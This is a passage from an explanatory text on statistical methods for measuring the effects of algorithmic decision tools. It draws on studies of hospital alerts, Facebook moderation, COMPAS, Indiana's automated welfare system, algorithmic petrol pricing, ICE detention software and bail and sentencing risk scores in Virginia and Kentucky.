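Another check is to run the same analysis on something the treatment could not have changed. At Stanford, patients just above and just below a score of 65 did not differ significantly in age or other illnesses. Gallo and colleagues also looked for a jump at 65 among patients whose scores the hospital calculated but did not show to staff. They found a 2.7-point increase in escalations, which was not significant and was in the opposite direction from the main result. For Facebook, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed comments and violations from before the moderated comment and found no significant jumps.

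The hospital study has a less obvious weakness. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score of the stay, which the alert could affect. If early treatment keeps a patient's score at 66 when it would otherwise have reached 75, the group just above the cutoff gains someone sicker than the patients just below it, which would hide some of the benefit. This probably didn't matter much, because patients near the cutoff usually reached their highest score at or soon after the first alert.

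Sometimes the cases on the two sides are alike, but several things change at the cutoff. When Facebook deleted a comment, it warned the user, and it also suspended repeat offenders for one day. Comments just below the deletion cutoff were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion and its penalties with hiding. It doesn't show how deletion compares with leaving a comment alone.

If several factors change at the same cutoff, comparing cases on either side can't separate their effects, but data from before one of them was introduced can help. In Kentucky's bail courts, Albright found that other relevant factors changed at the same cutoff as a new recommendation, and had done so before the recommendation existed. Subtracting the earlier jump in outcomes at the cutoff from the later one removes the influence of those other factors, provided that influence stayed the same.

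### Scores with only a few values

When a risk score takes only whole-number values from 1 to 6, no cases fall just above or just below a cutoff. If the cutoff is between 4 and 5, the closest comparison for defendants who score 5 is defendants who score 4, who may be noticeably less risky. The estimated effect then depends on the assumed shape of the line relating scores to outcomes.

Suppose a court sends reminder calls to defendants who score 5 or 6. Among defendants who score 1, 2, 3 and 4, who get no calls, 8%, 12%, 18% and 26% miss court. Among those who score 5, who do get calls, 30% miss court. A straight line through the first four rates predicts 31% at a score of 5 without calls, so the calls seem to lower the rate by only one percentage point. But the first four rates rise by four points, then six, then eight. If the next rise would have been ten, 36% would have missed court without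 the calls, and the calls lowered the rate by six points. We can't determine from four rates which estimate is right, and data on more defendants with the same four scores won't help much.

The best remedy is to find the finer-grained score from which the reported score is derived. COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, gives each defendant a decile from 1 to 10, based on a raw score that runs continuously from about −3 to 3. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) uses the raw scores of defendants assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Two people with nearly equal raw scores can fall into different deciles, and sometimes into different risk categories, which makes a proper cutoff comparison possible.

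Cowgill (2018) examined how COMPAS scores affected bail in Broward. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) cites this study as showing that judges sometimes use the scores to set bail, and that what happens to defendants at this stage affects whether they reoffend. In *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, Jabri (2019) also warns that higher scores in Broward may lead to longer stays in jail before trial.

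This is a problem for the many researchers who have used Broward's records to judge COMPAS's accuracy. If a higher label changes how long someone spends in jail, and time in jail changes the chance of a later arrest, the records partly reflect the label's effects. A cutoff study can measure those effects, but only if it uses the score that the judge saw. The Broward data also contain a separate COMPAS score for failing to appear in court, which may be the one intended for pretrial decisions. If judges used that score, a cutoff on the reoffending score would show little or no jump, even if COMPAS influenced them strongly.

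### What happens far from the cutoff

A regression discontinuity estimates an effect only near the cutoff, which at Stanford means for patients with a score of about 65. A patient at 90 might get attention without any alert. Lowering the cutoff to 50 would send alerts about healthier patients, and staff might start to ignore the alerts. Each fitted line has data on only one side of the cutoff, so extending the lines to those scores doesn't help. Estimating an effect requires comparing patients with and without alerts, but nobody at 50 has an alert and hardly anybody at 90 lacks one.

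The same limit applies to the finding that hiding comments on Facebook had no measurable effect. Facebook's score cutoff for hiding comments was lower than its cutoff for deleting them, so the two results concern different kinds of comment. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that hiding might have a stronger effect at another cutoff.

A tool can even help many people without producing a jump at the cutoff. Suppose school counsellors ignore the labels and work down a list of students in order of score. They will treat students at 0.754 and 0.756 the same way, but a student at 0.4 will get help much sooner than before. Perdomo and colleagues looked for such effects by testing whether the scores helped a model predict graduation when it already had all the other information about each student. The scores might help if schools were acting on them. That test could not rule out zero effect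 either.

A cutoff study can also find a jump when the tool did no good overall. Suppose counsellors have a fixed number of hours, and each hour raises a student's chance of graduating by two percentage points. Before counsellors start using the tool, they give every student near the cutoff one hour. Afterwards, they give two hours to students just inside the high-risk group and none to students just outside it. The jump is four percentage points, but if the two groups are the same size, the average graduation rate hasn't changed. The study compares two groups that are both affected by the tool, so it can't detect that one of them lost hours because of it.

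To measure the effect of adopting a tool, researchers need data on people or periods without it. *Algorithms in Judges' Hands* studies COMPAS by comparing more than ten thousand Broward County court records from before and after the county introduced the tool.

The jump at the cutoff also doesn't show whether a school needed individual scores to find the right students. Perdomo and colleagues compared two models for choosing the 11% of students most in need of help. Of the students picked using all the available information, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked using only information about their school and district. If a programme raised any such student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, it would do about as much good in either group. The second model needs much less data, but it overlooks struggling students in successful schools.

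### Algorithms with many inputs

The examples so far have one score and one cutoff, but many rules combine several inputs. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the method to these cases. An algorithm bases its recommendation only on recorded inputs, so if two cases have nearly the same inputs and get different recommendations, the difference is close to random. The difficulty is finding such cases when the boundary runs through dozens of dimensions. Narita and Yata avoid having to map it:

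1. Put every input on a common scale, so that a small difference means the same for each.
2. For each real case, generate many imaginary cases at random within a small distance of it.
3. Run the algorithm on the imaginary cases and record the share that get the recommendation.
4. Drop real cases for which the share is 0 or 1, because nothing similar to them got a different recommendation.
5. Compare the remaining cases that did and did not get the recommendation, adjusting for the share. As in the fuzzy design, scale the result by how much the recommendation changed the treatment.

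Suppose a government funds hospitals that have low profits and treat many poor patients. A hospital exactly at the profit cutoff, with well over the required number of poor patients, gets a share of one half because half of its imaginary neighbours qualify. A hospital at both cutoffs gets a quarter because a neighbour must meet both criteria. A high-profit hospital far from both cutoffs gets zero and drops out. The adjustment in the last step avoids treating a hospital with a share of 0.9 as comparable to one with a share of 0.1.

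Narita and Yata applied this to American relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, part of a $175 billion programme. Qualifying under the government's formula raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect on how many COVID-19 patients hospitals took. With the adjustment, their estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients for every extra $1 million. A simple comparison suggested that the same amount let a hospital take 5.58 more patients, but this was misleading because the hospitals that got more money were different to begin with.

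The formula in this study is a fixed eligibility rule, but the method also works for machine learning models and algorithms that randomize some of their recommendations. It uses cases along the whole boundary, so it draws on more of the data than a comparison at a single cutoff. The result is still an average over cases near the boundary and gives no information about cases far from it.

The researcher also needs to run the exact algorithm that was in use at the time, which a company may not allow. For a tool that reads free text, even defining a small distance is hard. Changing one word of a medical note might matter a great deal or not at all, so a researcher would need another way to find patients who were nearly the same.

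## Comparing outcomes before and after a tool arrives or changes

To measure the effect of adopting a tool, which cutoff studies don't measure, researchers can compare outcomes before and after the tool arrived or changed. Ideally, they also compare outcomes in similar places that didn't have the tool.

### Subtracting the change that would have happened anyway

Suppose some of a state's counties start using a risk score in bail hearings and the others do not. The share of defendants released before trial then changes as follows:

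| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed counties | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Unexposed counties | 38% | 42% | +4 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (unexposed after − unexposed before)

Here the estimate is (52 − 40) − (42 − 38), or 8 percentage points. Looking only at the exposed counties would give 12 points, including the 4 points by which release rates rose even without the score. Comparing the two groups only afterwards would give 10 points, including the 2-point gap that existed from the start. The same method works when a tool becomes unavailable, as ChatGPT did during Italy's temporary ban in 2023.

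With many counties and months, researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression:

*Y* = county effect + month effect + *δD* + error

*D* is 1 for a county in the months when it has the tool and 0 otherwise. The county effects account for lasting differences between counties, the month effects account for changes that all counties share, and *δ* is the estimated effect of the tool.

This estimate relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that release rates in the exposed counties would also have risen by 4 points, to 44%, without the score. Nobody can observe whether that is true. Whether the assumption is plausible also depends on whether we measure change in points or in proportion to the starting rate. If the unexposed counties had gone from 10% to 14%, the calculation in points would still give an effect of +8. But that rise is two-fifths of the starting rate,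 and the same proportional rise would have taken the exposed counties from 40% to 56%, making the effect −4. Comparing groups that start at similar levels largely avoids this problem.

Researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the tool arrived. An event-study plot takes the gap between the groups in each period and subtracts the gap in the last period before the tool arrived. If the trends were parallel, the plotted values before the start date should be close to zero. If the gap was already widening by 2 points per period, perhaps 2 of the 8 points would have appeared anyway. Flat early values are reassuring, but they can't rule out another event that affected only the exposed counties when the tool arrived.

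### Indiana's automated welfare offices

In December 2006, Indiana awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to process applications and renewals for food assistance (SNAP), cash assistance for poor families with children (TANF) and health insurance for people on low incomes (Medicaid). In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) used the rollout to measure how enrolment changed.

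Before the change, a local caseworker guided each family through the process face to face. Afterward, people applied online or by phone and spoke to a different operator each time they called. The operators worked through tasks from a computerized queue, and the state still made the final decisions on eligibility. The new system used no risk score, so the study measures the effects of automating paperwork and removing caseworkers.

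The system reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May 2008. Call centres were soon overwhelmed, and the state halted the expansion in January 2009 with 33 of its 92 counties still on the old system. It ended the contract that December.

Officials had left the biggest cities until last, so the exposed counties were on average smaller, poorer and more rural. But Wu and Meyer found that, excluding the two most populous counties, SNAP enrolment in the exposed counties and the rest had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout. Their event-study plot is flat for the three years before automation, then shows a sharp drop in SNAP enrolment.

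| Programme | Effect on enrolment after one year | Average effect over three years | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP | −15% | −10.1% | −3%, not significant |
| TANF | −24% | −19.0% | No difference |
| Medicaid | −4% | −2.8% | −2% |

A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed much of this effect. Six months after automation, the share of people receiving SNAP had fallen by 10% in the first group of counties but by 3% or less in the later ones. By the time the later counties automated, the Great Recession was pushing enrolment up across the state, and only a comparison with unexposed counties can show how much higher it would have been without automation.

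The results for SNAP and TANF are more convincing than those for Medicaid. IBM automated whole regions at a time, so a local shock in one region could look like an effect of automation. When Wu and Meyer allow for this, the three-year estimates for SNAP and TANF remain significant only at the 10% level, and the Medicaid estimate is no longer significant. They also checked programmes that IBM did not run. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely changed, as expected, but enrolment in Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by 2–3%. Automation may have caused this fall if caseworkers had been telling people about the benefit. But if the exposed counties were diverging from the others for unrelated reasons, a divergence of that size could account for most of the Medicaid effect, though not for the effects on SNAP and TANF.

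Wu and Meyer also compared the whole state with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other states (mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky) chosen to match Indiana's earlier SNAP enrolment. Indiana's enrolment fell about 10% below the mixture's at the worst point. A 15% fall in the exposed counties, which had 48% of the caseload, would lower the state total by only about 7%. Automation may therefore have hurt the unexposed counties too, for instance because about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. In that case the main estimates are too low. However, adding border counties in neighbouring states as comparisons barely changed the main estimates, so the gap between 7% and 10% may be noise.

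### Who lost their benefits

A fall in enrolment is not necessarily harmful, and some of the people who left Indiana's rolls were probably ineligible. The state's governor had complained of fraud and error, and its SNAP overpayment rate fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country.

Wu and Meyer linked the welfare records to tax returns to find out who left. In the exposed counties, people who left SNAP after automation had past incomes 7.9% lower, and a disability rate 5.1% higher, than those who would have left without it. New entrants' past incomes were also 8.9% lower, which suggests that the new process deterred better-off applicants. The two effects partly cancel out in the average for everyone still enrolled. The system removed some of the people who needed aid most, but someone who looked only at that average would see slightly poorer recipients and might conclude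 that automation had improved the targeting of aid.

Most of the difference between the programmes came from their rules. Among people enrolled in all three before the rollout, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, SNAP by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. These are the same people, so differences in need or ability can't explain the gap. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients usually renewed once a year. At each renewal, people could lose their benefits because of a lost document or an unanswered call.

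One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. According to the complaint in the state's lawsuit against IBM, she called to explain and lost her benefits anyway.

### When places adopt a tool at different times

Indiana's counties adopted the system in three waves. This can bias the standard regression, because it uses counties that already have the system as comparisons for counties that are just getting it.

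Suppose a risk score raises a court's release rate by 4 points in its first year and by 10 points from the second year on, and nothing else changes. Court A adopts it in 2021 and Court B in 2022. From 2021 to 2022, Court B's rate rises by 4 points, while Court A's rises by 6 as the effect grows from 4 to 10. Using Court A as the comparison gives 4 − 6 = −2, so the score seems to lower the release rate by 2 points even though it raised the rate in both courts. The regression averages this misleading comparison with valid ones, so its overall estimate can be too small or have the wrong sign.

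The usual remedy is to compare each new adopter only with places that have never had the tool or don't have it yet. Researchers can build a separate dataset for each wave of adopters, containing those adopters and the places without the tool, and then stack the datasets into a single regression. Callaway and Sant'Anna's method instead estimates the effect separately for each wave and period and averages the results. Researchers can also calculate how much weight the standard regression gives to each kind of comparison.

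In Indiana, comparisons with counties that never got the system carried 82–87% of the weight, and comparisons between waves carried only 8–11%. All three waves came within seven months of each other, in data covering six to nine years. The stacked estimates were therefore generally within 10% of the standard ones, and always slightly larger. The bias could be much larger if courts adopted a score gradually over a decade and judges changed how they used it.

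### German petrol stations and their rivals

Difference-in-differences also assumes that one group's tool doesn't affect the other group. That is a poor assumption for software that sets prices, because a petrol station's best price depends on what the station across the road charges.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, which provides excellent data for researchers and for any software that tracks competitors. Two of the four researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarize the methods and results in a shorter article with the same title.

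No public record lists which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from four signs: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifted abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of their shifts came around the summer of 2017.

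Stations that choose new software may also have better managers or a changing local market. Assad and colleagues therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that the brand's headquarters was supporting it, and estimated the effect of adoption only from the differences that this support created. The logic resembles the division used at Alibaba to get from the effect of access to the effect of use. It requires that a brand's support affects margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, only through the software. If so, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

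This average combines markets where adoption had different effects. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. For example, if one station in each of 100 two-station towns bought the software, these results imply that margins would not change. If both stations bought it in 50 of those towns, the number of adopters would be the same, but margins in those 50 towns would rise by almost 40%. A single effect per station cannot describe both cases, so researchers have to compare whole markets.

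The pattern also helps explain why margins rose. If the software only predicted demand better, stations without competitors and stations that were the only adopters in their market should have benefited too. Where all the stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This makes undercutting pointless, because the rival matches the lower price before many customers can switch. According to Assad and colleagues' 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted, as we would expect if the software had to learn this behaviour. The estimated price rise in two-station markets in that draft was 4 cents per litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

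The main uncertainty is which stations adopted. The 2021 draft used different signs of adoption, classified about 30% of stations as adopters and estimated an average rise in margins of 9% instead of 15%. The average is therefore sensitive to how adopters are identified. But both versions found no rise in margins for stations without competitors or in markets where only some stations adopted, so I trust that pattern more than the average.

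The study also cannot establish whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, the supplier could coordinate their prices, whereas different programs would each have to learn independently to avoid competing. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) examines shared suppliers directly, in electricity markets where battery owners delegate their bids. It finds that the shared algorithms account for how one battery's bids affect other batteries, and that 83% of this spillover goes to batteries owned by other firms.

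People may weaken a pricing algorithm's effect if they stay involved. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. They repeatedly overrode it or undercut its prices, and there was only limited evidence that it helped them collude. By contrast, companies that sell petrol-pricing software say most of their customers let it run without intervening.

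### One date and no comparison group

When a whole state changes its rules on one day, as Kentucky did in its 2011 bail reform, it has no unaffected counties to use as a comparison. Researchers then have to use earlier data alone to predict what would have happened without the change. One approach is regression discontinuity with the start date as the cutoff.

This comparison assumes that outcomes would have continued smoothly without the tool. Nothing else that affects outcomes can have changed on the same date, the mix of cases must stay the same, and officials must record outcomes in the same way. These assumptions are harder to defend than those for a score cutoff. A large dataset may contain thousands of people with scores very close to the cutoff, but a court handles a limited number of cases in the days around a start date. Including more months adds cases but also allows more time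 for something else to change.

On 14 January 2013, Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, began scoring defendants with a tool from Ohio that considers their age, past missed hearings, earlier jail terms, employment, housing and drug use. Sloan and colleagues compared people booked into jail just before and just after that date. The share with a score rose by about 80 percentage points. The share released without paying rose by 3 to 5 points, and the share held for more than two days fell by about 3 points. The effects on release and detention are intention-to-treat effects, because they include defendants who were never scored.

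Comparing defendants booked before and after the start date seems fair. The county had not advertised the date, and it applied to the day of booking, which judges do not control. The number of bookings did not jump at that date, and the defendants booked before and after it were similar. Sloan and colleagues also repeated the analysis for 910 earlier dates on which nothing had happened. About 2% of these dates produced a larger rise in release than the real one, and about 4% produced a larger fall in detention. The real changes are therefore unusual, though not far outside what the county's normal fluctuations could produce.

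Pretrial arrests for new violent crimes did not rise. Arrests for new non-violent crimes may have risen by about one percentage point, but that estimate was not reliably different from zero.

The effect on release also seems to have disappeared after about two months. Sloan and colleagues suggest that judges and staff, who had received training around the start date, may have lost their initial enthusiasm. A jump at the start date measures only the immediate effect. If a score raises the release rate by 4 percentage points for two months and then has no effect, the average effect over the first year is about 0.7 percentage points.

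**A tool stops recommending release.** US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to help officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. The software could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the option to recommend release. An ICE spokesperson confirmed the change to Vice (*ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*). Hausman (2025) found that releases immediately fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5% (*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*).

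Immigration enforcement was becoming harsher throughout 2017, but a gradual change would have reduced releases gradually, and they dropped suddenly at a single date. A written order to officers on the same day could have caused the same drop, and the study has no comparison agency to rule that out. Still, the officers' behavior is consistent with an effect of the software. Before the change, they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. They did so only slightly more often afterwards, even though the software now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the software's advice.

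Besides removing the option, ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds and changed how the software scored flight risk, so Hausman cannot separate the effects of the changed scores from those of the changed recommendations. The study does show that an agency can halve its release rate by editing software, without publicly changing its policy.

Some comparisons cover long periods instead of the days around a start date. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* examines whether judges in Broward County, Florida, became more or less likely to include confinement in a sentence once they had COMPAS scores. It uses a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of which factors influence which others, to decide what to adjust for when comparing defendants from the two periods.

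People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before, and people it rated high risk were much more likely. Confinement fell overall for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened because Black defendants tended to have higher scores. For example, if confinement falls from 30% to 22% in one group and from 20% to 8% in another, the gap grows from 10 points to 14 even though both groups benefit.

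The overall fall in confinement is weak evidence about COMPAS, because American courts were sending fewer people to prison anyway. The difference between defendants with low and high scores is more informative, because a general move towards leniency would not make confinement more likely for the high-risk group. But the comparison can adjust only for differences that appear in the court records, and the study describes its findings as potential associations.

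### Twenty-two studies of risk tools

Most early research on risk tools had no better comparison than outcomes before and after adoption. Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Post-Conviction Placements*, searched for all studies up to August 2017 that compared detention, imprisonment or release between people assessed with a tool and people who were not. They found 22, covering more than 1.4 million people. Seventeen were before-and-after comparisons, and only one was a randomized trial.

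Thirteen of the studies reported enough data to combine. On average, the tools were associated with less detention and imprisonment (odds ratio 0.63), equivalent to a detention rate of about 30% instead of 40%. They were also associated with a smaller reduction in reoffending of any kind (odds ratio 0.85).

Viljoen and colleagues judged 13 of the 22 studies to be at serious risk of bias. Many did not check whether people assessed with and without a tool had similar ages and criminal records. Seven studies had serious problems because other reforms, such as new alternatives to juvenile detention, arrived alongside the tool. Few studies accounted for the general decline in American imprisonment.

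The timing of the data can also create a false effect. The Arnold Foundation, which developed the PSA, reported that reoffending fell immediately after courts began using it, but a later reanalysis attributed the fall to delays in processing cases. This can happen when a dataset includes only finished cases, because recent defendants then appear in it only if their cases ended quickly, which gave them less time to be arrested again.

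Another result in the review may have a similar explanation. In one study of young offenders, placements in custody or other facilities fell from 46–47% to 31–33% at sites that started with high rates, but rose from 8% to 21% at a site that started with a low one. The tools may have made decisions more consistent, but unusually high and low rates also tend to move back towards the average on their own. Without similar sites that had no tool, we can't tell how much of the change would have happened anyway.

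When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies at serious risk of bias, neither the fall in detention and imprisonment nor the fall in reoffending was statistically significant. Using fewer studies also reduces precision, so the tools may still have had an effect, but Viljoen and colleagues rated the strength of the evidence as low. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose 2026 review includes more recent research, conclude that tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effect at ICE was much larger, possibly because ICE officers answer to supervisors, while judges are free to disagree with a tool.

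## Combining cutoffs and dates in the Virginia and Kentucky courts

In the Virginia and Kentucky courts, researchers can compare cases on either side of a score cutoff and cases before and after a start date. In Virginia, the two comparisons seem to give contradictory results. In Kentucky, combining them separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score behind it.

### Virginia's plan to keep low-risk offenders out of jail

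In 1994, Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk score to choose them. Courts across the state began using the score on 1 July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response, but detected no fall in incarceration or improvement in public safety.

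The score applies to people convicted of drug, theft or fraud felonies who have no violent convictions and whose recommended sentence under the state's guidelines is jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total is below a cutoff, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative punishment. For someone facing up to a year in jail, the alternative is probation or another sentence without jail. Someone facing prison may get a shorter jail sentence instead.

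A judge who follows the recommendation doesn't have to justify the lighter sentence in writing, but a judge who declines faces no penalty, because the usual sentence also remains within the guidelines. In a working paper with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that judges diverted 44% of the people recommended for diversion based on their scores, some of whom they would have diverted without the recommendation.

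### Judges responded, but incarceration did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants just inside the cutoff for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it, and that their sentences were about 23% shorter. The two groups had similar ages, offences and criminal records, so there was no sign that officials had deliberately moved people across the cutoff. Most felony sentences in Virginia follow guilty pleas, and the lawyers have often already agreed on the sentence, so part of the difference may come from prosecutors.

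The published version confirms the effect on sentence length, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In their *Online Appendix* (2023), Stevenson and Doleac estimate a gap of 0.235 on a roughly logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.45. This means sentences are about 21% shorter just inside the range than just outside it. In months, the gap is 1.75, compared with an average sentence of 10.7.

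Stevenson and Doleac used difference-in-differences to measure the effect of adopting the score. They compared the change in sentences for eligible offenders after July 2002 with the change for people whose felonies or records made them ineligible. The table shows the working paper's results beside those in the later appendix, with 95% intervals calculated from its standard errors.

| Effect of adopting the score | 2019 working paper | Appendix to the published article |
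|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | No significant change | +1.0 point (−0.7 to +2.7) |
| New felony conviction within three years | About +1 point, significant | +0.8 points (−0.3 to +1.9) |
| Chance of jail or prison for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | +4 points | +3.9 to +4.9 points, depending on the years and comparison group |

The cutoff result and the first row of the table can both be true if judges became more lenient towards people with a recommendation and harsher towards people without one.

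Suppose that before the risk score is introduced, 80% of eligible defendants at every level of risk go to jail or prison. Afterwards, 40% of defendants are recommended for diversion, and their incarceration rate falls by 3.6 points to 76.4%. The rate for the other 60% rises by 2.4 points to 82.4%. The gap between the groups is now 6 points, the same as at Virginia's cutoff. But the overall rate is still 80%, because 40% of 3.6 and 60% of 2.4 are both 1.44, so the two changes cancel out.

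Stevenson and Doleac's study of Virginia left out six court circuits that had piloted an earlier version of the risk score. The other courts had no scores from before July 2002, so they predicted them from other information in the files. After adoption, sentences fell by about 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest. The state had designed the score only to make sentences more lenient, but judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation for leniency as a reason to be strict.

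The opposite happened with a separate score for sex offenders, which Virginia introduced in 2001. A high score raised the top of the guideline range, so it could only make the recommendation harsher. Defendants just above the first cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34% longer. Yet after courts adopted the score, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter. These estimates come from the working paper and rest on few cases, since sex offenders made up only 3% of its felony sample.

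### Why reoffending did not fall

If judges had moved prison places from safer people to riskier ones, crime could have fallen with the same number of people locked up. Stevenson and Doleac cite a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm making bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Virginia's results show no comparable fall, as the interval in the published appendix allows a drop in reoffending of at most about 0.3 percentage points. With six or eight years of data instead of four, Stevenson and Doleac find a statistically significant rise in reoffending of about one percentage point.

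The evidence doesn't fit one possible explanation, which is that jail and prison make people more likely to reoffend and so could cancel the benefit of locking up riskier people. Stevenson and Doleac tested this using the jump in incarceration at the cutoff, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

The score also predicts poorly, with an AUC of 0.579, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Stevenson and Doleac tested whether a better model would help by training a machine learning model on many more facts about each defendant, including race, but its AUC was only 0.591. They point out that the score covers people with broadly similar offences, who are harder to rank than a mixture of all offenders. A modern model might do better with richer data.

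A simple calculation suggests that a large fall in reoffending was unlikely. In the example above, using the score shifts jail or prison places from some defendants to others, and the number of places shifted equals 1.44% of all defendants. Even if one shift in five prevented a new conviction, the reoffending rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points, too little for this study to detect reliably. The result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but weak evidence about whether the reallocation helped slightly.

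### Young defendants and Black defendants

Judges also had goals that conflicted with the score. Being under 30 adds 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison add only nine. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature. Stevenson and Doleac find that defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge.

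This leniency only partly offset the score's effect. Relative to older defendants, young defendants still became about 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than before 2002.

To find out what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation, Stevenson and Doleac replaced the actual sentences with simulated ones. In the working paper, the relative increase in incarceration for young defendants was 15 points instead of 4. The size depends on what sentence a diverted person gets, and on what judges do with everyone else. The appendix tries four alternatives:

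| Simulated sentences | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants | Relative change for defendants under 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone recommended for diversion serves no time | −19 points | +12 points |
| Those facing jail serve no time; those facing prison serve 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |
| As in the row above, but people without a recommendation get the average sentence for similar cases | +5 points | +11 points |
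| As in the row above, but everyone recommended for diversion serves no time | −7 points | +16 points |

The last two rows probably overstate incarceration. If nine similar people get probation and one gets ten months, the average sentence is one month, and giving everyone that average puts all ten in jail. The first two rows avoid this problem. They suggest that full compliance would have kept many people out of jail, as the state wanted, but would have increased the incarceration of young defendants relative to older ones two or three times as much as the score did.

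The results for race are less clear. The score doesn't include race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. Stevenson and Doleac attribute most of that gap to differences in past incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. They found no evidence that adopting the score widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide, though they could not rule out a relative increase of about 12% in Black defendants' sentences. But gaps widened in the courts that responded most to the score.

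Judges' use of discretion may have contributed. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. The gap barely changed when Stevenson and Doleac also adjusted for their own risk prediction, which included race. Discretion softened the score's effect on young people but disadvantaged Black defendants.

The working paper also reports that judges seemed to use the score less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that judges didn't find it useful. The abstract of the 2024 article doesn't repeat this finding, and an appendix result fits it poorly. If judges had largely stopped using the score, its effect on young defendants should look smaller when the data cover more years after adoption. Instead, the estimate is 4.1 points with one year of data on each side of the start date and 4.9 points with four. The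 difference is well within the margin of error, so use of the score may have declined somewhat, but there is little sign that judges stopped using it.

### Kentucky recommends release without money bail

Kentucky changed its bail law on 8 June 2011 to reduce its jail population. Its courts already had a risk score from 0 to 24, based on 12 yes-or-no questions. A court officer phoned the judge within a day of an arrest and described the case, sometimes including whether the defendant was rated low risk (0–5), moderate risk (6–13) or high risk (14 or more). The judge then set bail within a few minutes.

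The new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could still require money bail after giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

The recommendation was far more lenient than the judges had been. Albright calculates that 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that rate, the state would have had to set the cutoff at a score of about 4 instead of 14.

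Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the reform found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the start of 2016, more than half of this increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges were "going back to their prior ways". A researcher at a Kentucky policy centre told the same outlet that judges were overriding the tool. The initial effect in Travis County, Texas, also disappeared, after about two months.

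Kentucky replaced its score with the PSA in July 2013, so the decline occurred under two different tools. Among other changes, the roughly 150-page law of 2011 directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, which would leave judges with a more serious mix of cases. The 13-point increase therefore measures the effect of the whole reform, not of the score, which existed before the law.

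### Subtracting one jump from another

Albright set out to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The score was calculated the same way from March 2011 to June 2013, so any effect of the new recommendation in that period can't come from better predictions. Albright also dropped the offences for which police were supposed to stop making arrests, which left about 131,000 cases.

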